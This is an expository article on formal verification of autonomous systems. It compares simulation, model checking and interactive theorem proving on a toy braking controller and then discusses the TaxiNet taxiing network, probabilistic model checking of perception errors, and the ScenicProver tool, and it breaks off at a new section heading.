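# Simulation, Model Checking and Interactive Theorem Proving for AI Systems

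## The three methods, shown on one small braking controller

Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a system meets a stated requirement. It needs a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do, and a procedure that checks the system against it by fixed rules instead of an engineer's judgement. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and programmers have used it to find bugs and security holes. Researchers are now trying to apply it to systems that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars, whose requirements and surroundings are harder to describe.

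The methods fall roughly into three families. Simulation-based verification runs the system in a simulator and automatically checks each run against the specification. In model checking, an algorithm examines every behaviour that a mathematical model of the system allows. In interactive theorem proving, a person builds a proof with a program called a proof assistant, which checks each step. A car approaching a wall can illustrate all three, with numbers small enough to check by hand or with a twenty-line program.

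### The question and the car

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and a specification, the property Φ. The verifier checks whether S, operating in E, satisfies Φ. It answers yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a concrete behaviour that violates Φ.

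Take a car that drives straight at a wall d metres away, with d a whole number from 0 to 200, at a speed v of 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 40 m/s. Time moves in steps of one second. If the car brakes, it loses 4 m/s over the second, so its average speed during that second is v − 2:

d′ = d − v + 2,  v′ = v − 4

If it accelerates, it gains 4 m/s and its average speed is v + 2:

d′ = d − v − 2,  v′ = v + 4

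S is the controller that chooses the pedal. A car that sheds 4 m/s every second needs v²/8 metres to stop, so it can stop before the wall exactly when v² ≤ 8d. The controller accelerates only if the state one second later would still satisfy v² ≤ 8d and v ≤ 40. Otherwise it brakes, or keeps the car still if it has already stopped. E is everything relevant outside the controller: the two pairs of equations, a wall that does not move, and sensors that report d and v exactly. Φ is the requirement that d never drops below 0.

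From a standstill at 200 metres, the car accelerates for seven seconds, reaches 28 m/s with 102 metres left, and brakes to a halt 4 metres short of the wall. It then creeps forward and stops touching the wall, at zero speed. Φ permits this, so an engineer who wants to rule it out has to change Φ. For example, *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) requires the distance from vehicle to obstacle to be at least some positive minimum at all future times. The paper writes this requirement in temporal logic, a logic with operators for "always" and "eventually".

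A car that never moves also satisfies Φ. Φ is a safety property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and safety properties are easy to satisfy by doing nothing. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from air traffic: an autonomous controller can keep the airspace free of conflict by grounding every aircraft, unless the specification also requires a minimum level of traffic. The car's specification also needs a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. This could be "the car eventually comes to rest less than 4 metres from the wall". The controller satisfies this too, because it always accelerates the car from rest when the wall is 4 metres or more away.

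E needs one more line to restrict where the car starts. A car that starts 10 metres from the wall at 40 m/s will hit it whatever the controller does. Of the 201 × 11 = 2,211 combinations of distance and speed, 770 violate v² ≤ 8d and make a crash unavoidable, so a fair question about the controller assumes that the car starts in one of the other 1,441.

For the toy controller, this assumption takes one inequality. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the variables that E would have to contain. The traditional remedy is to let the environment do anything within some loose constraints, but the verifier then reports many accidents that real traffic would not produce. Φ is easier to carry over to a real car. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" describes the whole car and mentions no component, so it is as easy to write for a car that measures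 distance with a neural network as for one that uses a simpler sensor.

### Three thousand clean runs

To verify the controller by simulation, we use a program that draws one of the 1,441 admissible starting states at random, runs the car until it stops for good, and checks at every step that d ≥ 0. Suppose it does this 3,000 times and the car never hits the wall.

If a randomly drawn run fails with probability p, then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, which is 0.1% for 3,000 runs. So if all 3,000 runs pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. If the rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of all 3,000 passing. A bound ten times lower requires ten times as many runs, so showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion runs,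 all passing.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the program sampled. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that statistical testing requires each test case to appear with the same probability as in real operation. Reliability engineers call the distribution of cases in real operation the operational profile. If real drivers approach the wall faster than the simulated ones, 3,000 passes are weak evidence that the controller will work for them. Even with the right profile, 3,000 random draws from 1,441 states will miss about 180 of them on average. Suppose a controller fails only when the car starts at 200 metres and 40 m/s, a state that no other run passes through. Its failure rate is 1 in 1,441, or 0.07%, which is within the bound, and one in eight campaigns of 3,000 runs would miss it.

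Engineers often replace the random draws with falsification, a directed search for a run that breaks the specification. Falsification tends to find faults sooner, but the simple statistical bound no longer applies because the runs don't follow the operational profile.

None of this is proof, but Seshia and colleagues still count it as formal verification. Their definition covers any technique that uses some part of formal methods, including simulation that starts from a formal specification and then makes a best-effort search for violations. They note that some people call this "semi-formal verification" and that car makers use it in practice. Here the formal part is the specification Φ, "d ≥ 0 at every step". Because it is written down, a program can check each run, and nobody has to watch a video of the car and decide whether it looked safe.

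Fisher and colleagues define the boundary of formal methods differently. They exclude software testing because no amount of it can show the absence of bad behaviour, and they reserve "semi-formal" for methods whose specification language is itself imprecise. But they also include a class of methods that check a formal property by running the real system instead of a logical model of it, and simulation against a formal Φ closely resembles that class. The disagreement is mostly about the label, since both groups accept that a set of runs without violations doesn't rule out violations in untried runs.

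### Every state in the table

A model checker checks every possible run. The toy has 2,211 states, and since the controller's choice depends only on d and v, each state has exactly one successor. The algorithm computes all the successors and follows the path from each state. Every step in which the car moves takes it at least 2 metres closer to the wall, so every path ends within about a hundred steps, either at rest or at a negative distance. The car never hits the wall from 1,441 of the states and always hits it from the other 770. The inequality v² ≤ 8d separates the states into the same two groups.

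This takes a laptop a few milliseconds and doesn't require knowing the inequality beforehand. Practical model checkers use much more sophisticated algorithms than a loop over a table, but the answer means the same thing. For the assumed starting states, the answer is yes rather than a percentage.

This method is limited by the size of the table. Two such cars, each with its own distance and speed, have 2,211² joint states, or about 4.9 million, and three have nearly 11 billion. This exponential growth in the number of states as components are added is called state explosion. It forces engineers to work with abstractions, which are simplified models of the system that are feasible to analyze. The toy model is itself an abstraction. It includes speeds of 20 m/s and 24 m/s but not 21.7 m/s, and the exhaustive check covers only the states in the table.

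### Every speed at once

A proof can cover all real speeds and distances, including a speed of 21.7 m/s, without listing them. The braking rate can also be any positive number b instead of 4, which changes the stopping condition from v² ≤ 8d to v² ≤ 2bd. The claim to prove is that if this condition holds before a second of braking, it also holds afterwards.

Braking for one second gives v′ = v − b and d′ = d − v + b/2. Multiply the second equation by 2b, and square the first:

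2bd′ = 2bd − 2bv + b²

v′² = v² − 2bv + b²

The last two terms are identical in both lines. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

2bd′ − v′² = 2bd − v²

so braking does not change the safety margin at all. If the margin was zero or more, it still is. The same algebra works for any fraction t of a second in place of the full second, so the car is also safe between the ticks of the clock, a question that the one-second table never raises.

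Three cases remain. If v is smaller than b, the car stops partway through the second after covering v²/2b metres, which is at most d. If the controller accelerates, it has already checked that the next state satisfies the condition. If the car stays put, nothing changes. The condition holds at the start and every step preserves it, so by induction it always holds. Since v² is never negative, the condition implies that d is never negative either.

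Unlike the model checker, the proof needed a person to supply an invariant, a statement that every step preserves. Φ requires only that d ≥ 0, and the proof replaces it with the stronger statement v² ≤ 2bd. The proof fails with d ≥ 0 alone, because a car at distance 0 and speed 4 satisfies d ≥ 0 but ends the second at −2 even if it brakes as hard as it can. Finding the right invariant took only a little physics here, but in larger systems it can be most of the work.

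In exchange, the theorem covers infinitely many cars. If the manufacturer fits better brakes, the theorem already covers them, while the model checker has to run again with a new table. Fisher and colleagues list this kind of reuse among the main strengths of theorem proving. They note that anyone can replay the proof later, and that when the theorem changes, the software may need human help only with the steps that the change affects.

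### A planted fault

Now suppose a bug makes the controller accelerate instead of brake in exactly one state, when the car is 50 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 400/8 = 50 metres, so the car has no margin.

Simulation finds the fault only if a run passes through the state (50, 20). Working backwards from that state with the controller's rule shows that 63 of the 1,441 admissible starting states lead there. A program that picks starting states uniformly at random will therefore hit the wall in about 4% of its runs, and will need about 23 runs on average to find the fault. This case suits simulation well, because so few runs take little time or computation.

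A different tester might start every run with the car at rest. From rest, only six starting distances lead to the fault: 100, 136, 144, 180, 188 and 196 metres. A tester who draws distances between 145 and 179 metres can therefore collect 3,000 clean runs. The resulting 0.1% bound is true for those starts, but it doesn't cover a start at 180 metres, where the car crashes every time.

The model checker finds the fault on its first pass through the table and returns this trace, written as (distance, speed):

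(50, 20), (28, 24), (6, 20), (−12, 16)

In the first second, the car accelerates. It now needs 72 metres to stop and has 28. The controller correctly brakes for the next two seconds, but it is too late, and the car reaches the wall early in the third second at about 19 m/s. The trace shows that only the first pedal choice was wrong, though the crash came more than two seconds later. This is why Fisher and colleagues rate counterexamples highly for debugging. The tool produces them without guidance from the user.

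The proof assistant gives less help. In the acceleration case, the proof relied on the controller's own test of the next state. The faulty controller skips that test at (50, 20), so the user must separately prove that the next state, (28, 24), satisfies v² ≤ 8d. The proof stops there because this would require 576 ≤ 224, which is false.

In this small example, the leftover inequality shows what is wrong, but in general a stuck proof is ambiguous. The earlier attempt with d ≥ 0 failed in much the same way, although the controller was correct and only the invariant was too weak. The user has to work out whether the system is wrong, the theorem is wrong, or the proof needs a better idea, and Fisher and colleagues count this among the method's main weaknesses. Proof assistants often come with add-on tools that search for counterexamples, but a failed proof does not supply one by itself.

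### What a "yes" rests on

Logicians call a verification method sound if, given its model and assumptions, it never declares a faulty system correct. They call it complete if it can, in principle, settle every question in its class.

Enumerating the 2,211 states is both sound and complete. Given enough memory, the algorithm correctly answers every question of the form "can the car reach a bad state?", though a large enough model will exhaust any real computer. Random simulation is neither sound nor complete. A tester who takes 3,000 clean runs to mean "correct" will sometimes pass a faulty controller. Unless the system is small enough to run in full, simulation can find failures but can't establish that there are none. The failures it finds are real as far as the simulator is accurate. A proof assistant is designed above all to be sound, since accepting one false theorem would ruin it. Whether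 it can also be complete depends on the logic.

A method is sound only "given its model and its assumptions", and in practice a great deal depends on them. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 3 m/s per second instead of 4. A car at 20 m/s now needs 67 metres to stop, but the correct controller still lets it reach that speed with 50 metres left. The controller would have passed all three methods, because they all take the figure 4 from E and none of them checks it.

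The trusted base is everything that must be right for a verification result to hold but that the verification did not itself check. Here it includes the braking rate, the assumptions that the sensors are exact and the wall does not move, and the wording of Φ. Sogokon and colleagues, discussing a model-checking study of an unmanned aircraft, say that such a result depends on the formal statement meaning what the natural-language rule meant and on the model being a faithful abstraction of the real machine. Fisher and colleagues describe this dependence in model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

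The trusted base also includes verification software, and how much depends on the method. With simulation, the user trusts the simulator and the code that evaluates each run. When a model checker finds that a property holds, it usually reports only that result, so the user must trust the whole program unless it also outputs a certificate that a second tool can check. A proof assistant produces a proof that others can re-check, and many proof assistants check every step with a small kernel, so that bugs in the rest of the software can't let a false theorem through.

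### Three levels of logic

Fisher and colleagues call model checking "push-button", while a proof about the same car may need a person's help. The difference comes largely from the logic used to state the question.

Propositional logic has only whole statements, each true or false, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". An example is "if the car is at (50, 20), then the brake is on". Propositional logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm always terminates with the right answer, if only by trying every combination of true and false. In the toy controller, eight binary digits encode the distance and four encode the speed, so questions about a fixed number of steps become propositional formulas. Programs called SAT solvers can solve these without human help, but they may take a long time, since every extra digit doubles the number of combinations.

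First-order logic adds "for all" and "there exists" over individual objects such as numbers. One sentence can now state the braking step in full: for all d and all v, if v² ≤ 8d, then (v − 4)² ≤ 8(d − v + 2). This added power makes the logic undecidable in general. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. Kurt Gödel proved that every valid first-order sentence has a proof, so a systematic search will eventually find one. If the sentence is not valid, the search may run forever, and while it is running the user cannot tell whether it will eventually find a proof.

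Some subjects are easier to automate than the general case. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every first-order sentence about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. The braking sentence is one of these, so a program can prove it for every real speed without help. No such algorithm exists for the whole numbers.

Higher-order logic lets quantifiers range over properties, sets and functions as well as individual objects. The proof about the car relied on such a sentence when it used induction: for every property X, if X holds at second 0, and holds at each second whenever it held at the one before, then X holds at every second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) explains why first-order logic cannot express this. Any first-order theory that is true of the counting numbers is also true of some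 larger, uncountable structure, whereas the induction axiom, together with two simple axioms about "the next number", is true only of the counting numbers. First-order logic can only approximate the induction axiom, using a separate axiom for each property that a formula can describe.

Because a controller is a function from states to pedals, quantifiers over functions also let an engineer state a theorem about all controllers at once. An example is "every controller that accelerates only into states with v² ≤ 8d, and otherwise brakes or stands still, keeps the car from hitting the wall." This theorem applies equally to a hand-written rule and to a neural network behind a filter that enforces the condition.

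If "every property" in higher-order logic means literally every property, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no system of rules can prove all the valid sentences. Leon Henkin avoided this by letting "every property" range over a restricted collection. A complete set of rules then exists, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the axioms no longer single out the counting numbers. The logic is undecidable on either reading. A proof assistant for it can fill in routine steps and check everything it accepts, but no proof assistant can settle every question in the logic on its own, so a person (or some other source of ideas) has to guide it.

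### Two scales

In the braking example, the amount of manual work a method takes does not determine how strong its result is. Random simulation and the model checker both run unattended, but for the starting states in question, simulation gives a bound of 0.1% and the model checker gives certainty. A solver built on Tarski's result also runs unattended, and it proves the braking step for every real speed, while the table covers only 2,211 states. Someone could spend a day with a proof assistant proving beyond doubt that the controller never presses both pedals together, but this would not show that the car avoids the wall.

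The amount of human work depends on the logic used to state the question, the size of the model, and whether someone has to invent an invariant. The strength of the guarantee depends on what Φ requires, how much of the world is included in E, and whether the method covers all of that or only a sample. The two are connected, since ambitious statements tend to need richer logics, which are harder to automate. But an engineer choosing a method needs to assess them separately, because a fully automatic check can give a complete answer to a small question, while a proof that took experts months can assume a braking rate that isn't achievable on the real road.

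## A camera-steered aircraft on a taxiway: searching for failures by simulation

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the painted centreline of a runway or taxiway. Unlike the braking controller, which got its distance and speed from perfect sensors, TaxiNet relies on a camera on the right wing. A neural network estimates from each image how many metres the aircraft is to the left or right of the line (the cross-track error, or CTE) and how many degrees it points away from the line (the heading error). A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

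Boeing's specification is simply that the aircraft should stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The environment is much harder to write down than a stationary wall, because it includes sunlight, clouds, shadows and tyre marks, and nobody has a formula that turns these into the pixels of an image. A flight simulator can render those pixels, so simulation is the obvious method to try first.

### Scoring a run

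In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that runs simulations and checks them against a formal specification. Boeing provided the network without saying which images it was trained on, so the testers could not target known gaps in the training data.

They first wrote a program in Scenic, a language for defining probability distributions over scenes. The program draws a time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. Two times out of three it picks any of six cloud types without rain, and otherwise it draws an amount of rain and a matching cloud type. It places the aircraft up to 2,000 metres along the runway, up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, and at an angle of up to 30 degrees. VerifAI draws one scene from this program and passes it to the flight simulator X-Plane, which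 renders the camera images and moves the aircraft for 30 seconds while TaxiNet steers.

The team wrote the requirement in metric temporal logic, a temporal logic with time limits:

□(|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

The box means "at every moment". A plain yes or no would throw away useful information, since a run that drifts 1.45 metres off the line would count the same as one that never leaves it. VerifAI therefore computes a robustness score, ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For this formula, the score is the smallest margin at any moment of the run:

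ρ = min over t of (1.5 − |CTE(t)|)

Suppose the aircraft is 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.6 metres off the line at four successive moments. The margins are 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 metres, so ρ, the smallest margin, is 0.4 and the run passes. If the deviations are instead 0.3, 1.2, 2.3 and 0.8 metres, the third margin is −0.8, so ρ = −0.8 and the run fails, even though the aircraft then returns to within the limit.

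An aircraft that starts 8 metres off the line breaks this formula immediately. For such starts the team used a weaker formula, which requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the line within 10 seconds and stay there until the run ends. The score is 1.5 minus the aircraft's largest distance from the line, in metres, from the tenth second onward. An aircraft that starts 6 metres away and is at most 0.7 metres from the line after that point, reaching 0.7 at its farthest, scores 0.8.

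A search algorithm can also use the score to choose which scenes to try next. VerifAI can draw scenes at random, spread them evenly with Halton sampling, or choose them with an optimiser. One of its optimisers uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the probabilities towards the kinds of scene that scored worst. A later section describes the use of adaptive stress testing, another directed search, on aircraft collision avoidance.

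An optimiser helps only if scenes near a failure score worse than scenes far from one. That isn't true of the planted fault in the braking controller. Every run that misses the faulty state ends with the car 0 to 3 metres from the wall, no matter how close the run came to that state, so the scores can't guide the optimiser towards the fault.

### Early mornings, shadows and a crossing runway

Random sampling was enough to find failures in TaxiNet. Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 random scenes, and the aircraft satisfied the weaker formula in only 55.2% of them. In 9.1% it left the runway. With that many independent runs, chance could shift the 55.2% figure by about 1.5 percentage points. But the figure doesn't estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in service, because aircraft don't normally begin to taxi 8 metres off the line at a 30-degree angle.

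The table of scenes and scores was more useful than the rate. Plotting the scores against the time of day showed that TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. Scores also fell to about −30 between 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, which means the aircraft was more than 30 metres off the line. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, where the centreline and edge markings disappear from view.

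Clouds had a less obvious effect. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky, even though the runway was brightly lit. Comparing the images, the team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. To test whether the shadow caused the problem, they ran cloudless scenes that differed only in the time of day, once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations in TaxiNet's performance disappeared. This test would be hard to run at a real airport, because nobody can remove the aircraft's shadow without also changing the sunlight.

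The team then repeated the failing runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft satisfied the formula every time, so the controller was sound and all the failures came from the network's misreadings.

They generated new images from the Scenic program for retraining and kept the training set the same size as Boeing's. The last version in the table used a modified program that more often placed the aircraft near the crossing and at the start of the runway.

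| Training images | Runs that satisfied the formula | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread (Halton) scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes at the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on the varied scenes removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the crossing remained a problem. Even the last version usually strayed several metres there, and it did worse on the rest of the runway than the two versions above it. Adding failures to the training data can also lower performance. When the team trained the 82% version further with an extra batch of images from the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%. They call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and add that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intends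 to deploy.

They also checked whether the cross-entropy search could find the weak spots without the airport map. After about 1,200 runs on the 82% version, the search had moved 95% of its probability to the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, which contains the crossing.

### From the simulator to a test track

All of these failures happened in X-Plane. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used the same two tools on a self-driving car, then repeated selected simulations on a test track in California. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In the scenario, it turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

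The specification required more than 2.5 metres between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian at all times, so ρ was the smallest distance between them minus 2.5. This leaves little room in front of the car, because the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated the specification. The team chose two tests that had failed in simulation and five that had passed, and ran each several times on the track with a dummy on a motorised platform.

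The two failing tests produced 8 track runs, of which 5 were unsafe (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. The five passing tests produced 15 runs, of which 14 were safe (93.3%). These rates are rough because there were so few runs. Even if we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% unsafe rate is about 24% to 91%.

They still make a good case for simulating first. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to do around 25 runs. If failures on the track were as rare as in the simulator, randomly chosen tests would produce one failure in every 50 runs, or about one per full day of driving. The two tests chosen by simulation produced five failures in eight runs.

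The passing tests are more worrying, because simulation can make the car look safer than it is. In one of them, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres in one track run. To measure the gap between simulation and reality, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of the dummy's actual timings from the track five times. They defined the distance between two trajectories as the worst mismatch in metres or seconds. Real and simulated trajectories were 5 to 11 units apart, while repeated simulations of the same test were 1 to 4 units apart. The team concluded that the simulator was good enough to pick tests but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

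The simulator was deterministic, so the differences between repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, distinguishes such differences from the gap between simulation and reality, though they make that gap harder to measure.

Engineers can also check a simulated failure without using a track. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) turns the Scenic program into a search query over labelled recordings of real driving. If a simulated car fails when a pedestrian hesitates, the algorithm looks for real recordings that match the program, and engineers run the system on those. This needs no dummy or eight-person crew, but it can only find situations that somebody recorded, and the recording doesn't change if the car under test behaves differently from the recorded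 one.

### The network as a table of error rates

The model checker in the braking example went through a table of 2,211 states, but nobody can make such a table of all the images TaxiNet's camera might take. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the camera and the network in the model with measured error rates.

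They divided the aircraft's position into five zones and its heading into three (straight, left and right), which gives 15 states. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often it confused one zone with another. When the aircraft pointed straight, the network classified the heading correctly 67.5% of the time, as left 30.4% of the time and as right 2.1% of the time. The network was correct 95.7% of the time when the aircraft pointed left, but only 51.6% of the time when it pointed right.

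With these rates, the aircraft becomes a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The specification also changes. Failure now means straying more than 8 metres from the centreline, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway, or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability that the chain reaches such a state. Write P(s, s′) for the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step, and x_k(s) for the probability of failing within k steps of s. Then

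x_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x_{k−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. For a failure state x is always 1, and for every other state x_0 is 0. The algorithm starts from these values and applies the equation once per step.

The first two steps can be calculated by hand from the published rates. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. The controller makes a needless right turn with probability 0.27, mostly because the network so often outputs "left". This puts the aircraft to the right of the line, pointing right. From there, the controller turns right again with probability 0.037, taking the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. This second turn happens mainly when the network wrongly estimates both position and heading, as on the line and pointing left. The probability of both turns is 0.27 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01, and the corresponding path to the left adds almost nothing. In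 this coarse model, the aircraft therefore has about a 1% chance of turning too far within two steps.

PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, answers such questions for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second on a laptop. The time doesn't depend on the size of the network, since the chain contains only its error rates. (Verifying the network's own arithmetic is a different problem, which a later section takes up.)

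Păsăreanu and colleagues also used PRISM to assess a run-time guard, which checks the network's internal values and rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed the check, and on those the heading was right 76% of the time, compared with 70% without the guard. The guard lowered the computed probability of failure. After each rejection the aircraft takes another image, and it gives up after a fixed number of rejections in a row, which is ten in the published model. The chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, if each image's chance of rejection is independent of the others. But if the first image is rejected because of fog, the next nine probably will be too.

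The error rates are estimates. Of 2,101 images taken with the aircraft pointing left, the network misread none as "right", so the chain gives this dangerous mistake a probability of zero. By the 3/N rule, zero errors in 2,101 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. A tool called FACT can turn the counts into a confidence interval for the final answer, but it could not handle more than four steps in two hours, and the team left out transitions they had never observed.

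### When errors come in runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test images are independent draws from it. The chain also draws each reading independently, given the aircraft's position and heading. A smaller chain shows how much can depend on this last assumption.

Suppose a sensor misreads 2% of the time, and two misreadings in a row cause a failure. The chain has three states: the last reading was right, the last reading was wrong, and failure. Let f_k be the probability of failing within k steps from the first state, and g_k from the second. If errors are independent,

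f_k = 0.98 f_{k−1} + 0.02 g_{k−1}

g_k = 0.98 f_{k−1} + 0.02

Starting from f_0 = g_0 = 0 and repeating this 100 times gives f_100 = 0.038, so the system fails within 100 steps about 4% of the time.

Now suppose that once the sensor has misread, it has a 50% chance of misreading again, perhaps because the same shadow is still in the picture. The second equation becomes

g_k = 0.5 f_{k−1} + 0.5

and f_100 rises to 0.63.

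Part of this increase comes from a higher overall error rate. Errors now come in streaks, which would average two readings if the run didn't end at the first two consecutive errors, so a sensor that starts a streak 2% of the time is wrong in nearly 4% of all readings. The overall rate returns to 2% if streaks start about half as often, with probability 0.0102, and f_100 is then 0.40. A 2% error rate on a test set is therefore compatible with both a 4% and a 40% chance of failure, and an engineer cannot tell which is right from the error count alone.

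TaxiNet's errors cluster. In simulation, it performed poorly throughout shadowy afternoons and along an entire stretch of runway, but the 15-state chain has no variable for the time of day, the clouds or the distance along the runway. Simulation could reveal the effect of shadows because X-Plane draws them. The model checker computes an exact probability, but its model assumes that bad light never lasts longer than one image.

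Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) address part of this problem in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They found that TaxiNet estimates heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half the images were bright and half dark, the pooled error rate would be about 27%, and if errors were independent, two consecutive estimates would both be wrong 7.5% of the time. For a long dark stretch, the same calculation gives 21%.

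They therefore build a separate chain for each lighting condition. If P is the matrix of one-step probabilities in darkness, P^H gives the probabilities after H steps, and multiplying the matrices for successive stretches gives the probabilities for a journey from light to dark and back. They also derive rules that bound the failure probability when nobody knows in advance how the conditions will alternate. But within each condition, the chain still draws every reading independently. A shadow that crosses the picture on a bright afternoon would need its own condition, which the modeller would have to anticipate.

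Another approach keeps the camera in the model. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a small generative network to draw the image the camera would take from a given position under given conditions, such as lighting. Their algorithm first searches for failures by random simulation, then tries to prove the remaining starting positions safe under every combination of conditions at every step, so the proof does not assume independence. On an emergency-braking task with colour images, it found a failure or proved safety for more than 80% of the state space. For aircraft taxiing, they have so far only measured how closely the generated images match simulated camera images. They note that the guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the generated images are faithful to it.

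### Tests and proofs in one guarantee

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines simulation with theorem proving. An engineer divides the system into components and writes a contract for each, consisting of an assumption and a guarantee that must hold whenever the assumption does. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulated runs drawn from a Scenic program, a proof in the proof assistant Lean, or an assumption from an outside source, such as a manufacturer's data sheet. The tool combines the contracts into one for the whole system and records the evidence for each part.

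Their main example is a car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front, with both cars travelling at no more than 5.4 metres per second. The following car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. They assume the manufacturers promise that the radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate if the weather is clear. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. A Lean proof establishes this for about 35% of the scenes, so the tool can run all its tests on the other 65%.

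After eight hours of simulation, the tool concluded with 99.9% confidence that the distance reading is accurate in at least 95.59% of runs. The team assumed, also with 99.9% confidence, that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs. In the worst case, bad readings and bad braking never happen in the same run, so their probabilities add up. The combined figures are

0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459

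0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998

The addition is valid no matter how the two kinds of failure are related, so it avoids the problem in the three-state example. But we can multiply the confidences only if the two pieces of evidence were obtained independently.

The result is a guarantee of "94.59% correctness with 99.80% confidence". The first number means that in at least 94.59% of runs drawn from the Scenic program, the car keeps its distance or the run breaks one of the stated assumptions. The second means that if engineers repeated the whole analysis many times, at least 99.8% of the repetitions would produce a true bound. Vin and colleagues note that the guarantee applies to the simulated system, so neither number is the probability that the car is safe on a real road. They leave the difference between simulation and reality for future work.

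Testing the whole car without the sensor promises gave a bound of 91.55% after the same eight hours. The published logs suggest that this comparison overstates the method's benefit. Plain testing estimated that readings were accurate in 93.88% of runs, while the combined analysis, which counts the proved 35% as successes without simulating them, estimated 96.43%. Both drew from the same Scenic program, so if the simulated sensors met the manufacturers' promises, the two estimates should agree apart from chance. With thousands of runs on each side, chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes fail to meet the promises even in good conditions. The difference in estimates accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 points gained in the bound, and the narrower statistical margin for only half a point.

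A second example, a drone that flies along a wall in the wind, gives a cleaner comparison because neither analysis found a failure. Plain testing completed 1,752 runs in eight hours, which gave a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of a run without failure, at 99.9% confidence. In the combined analysis, proofs and sensor assumptions covered 53% of the scenes, so only the rest needed simulation. The tool simulated 1,738 runs and could count 3,718 once the covered scenes were included, which raised the bound to 99.81%. The proofs therefore more than doubled the number of runs that counted and roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate.

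The two examples were about equally complex. The team wrote the proofs for the car by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had the proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks every proof, so Lean would have rejected a faulty proof from the agent before it could lead to a false guarantee.

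## Robots and a lane-changing car: model checking beside testing and proof

TaxiNet's failures came from its camera. Robots also fail because their software does several things at once, in an order that varies from run to run. Thousands of simulated runs can miss a fault that occurs only in one rare order of events. Model checkers are built to try every order, and researchers have compared them with other methods on a Mars rover, a lane-changing car and a factory robot.

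### States, transitions and loops

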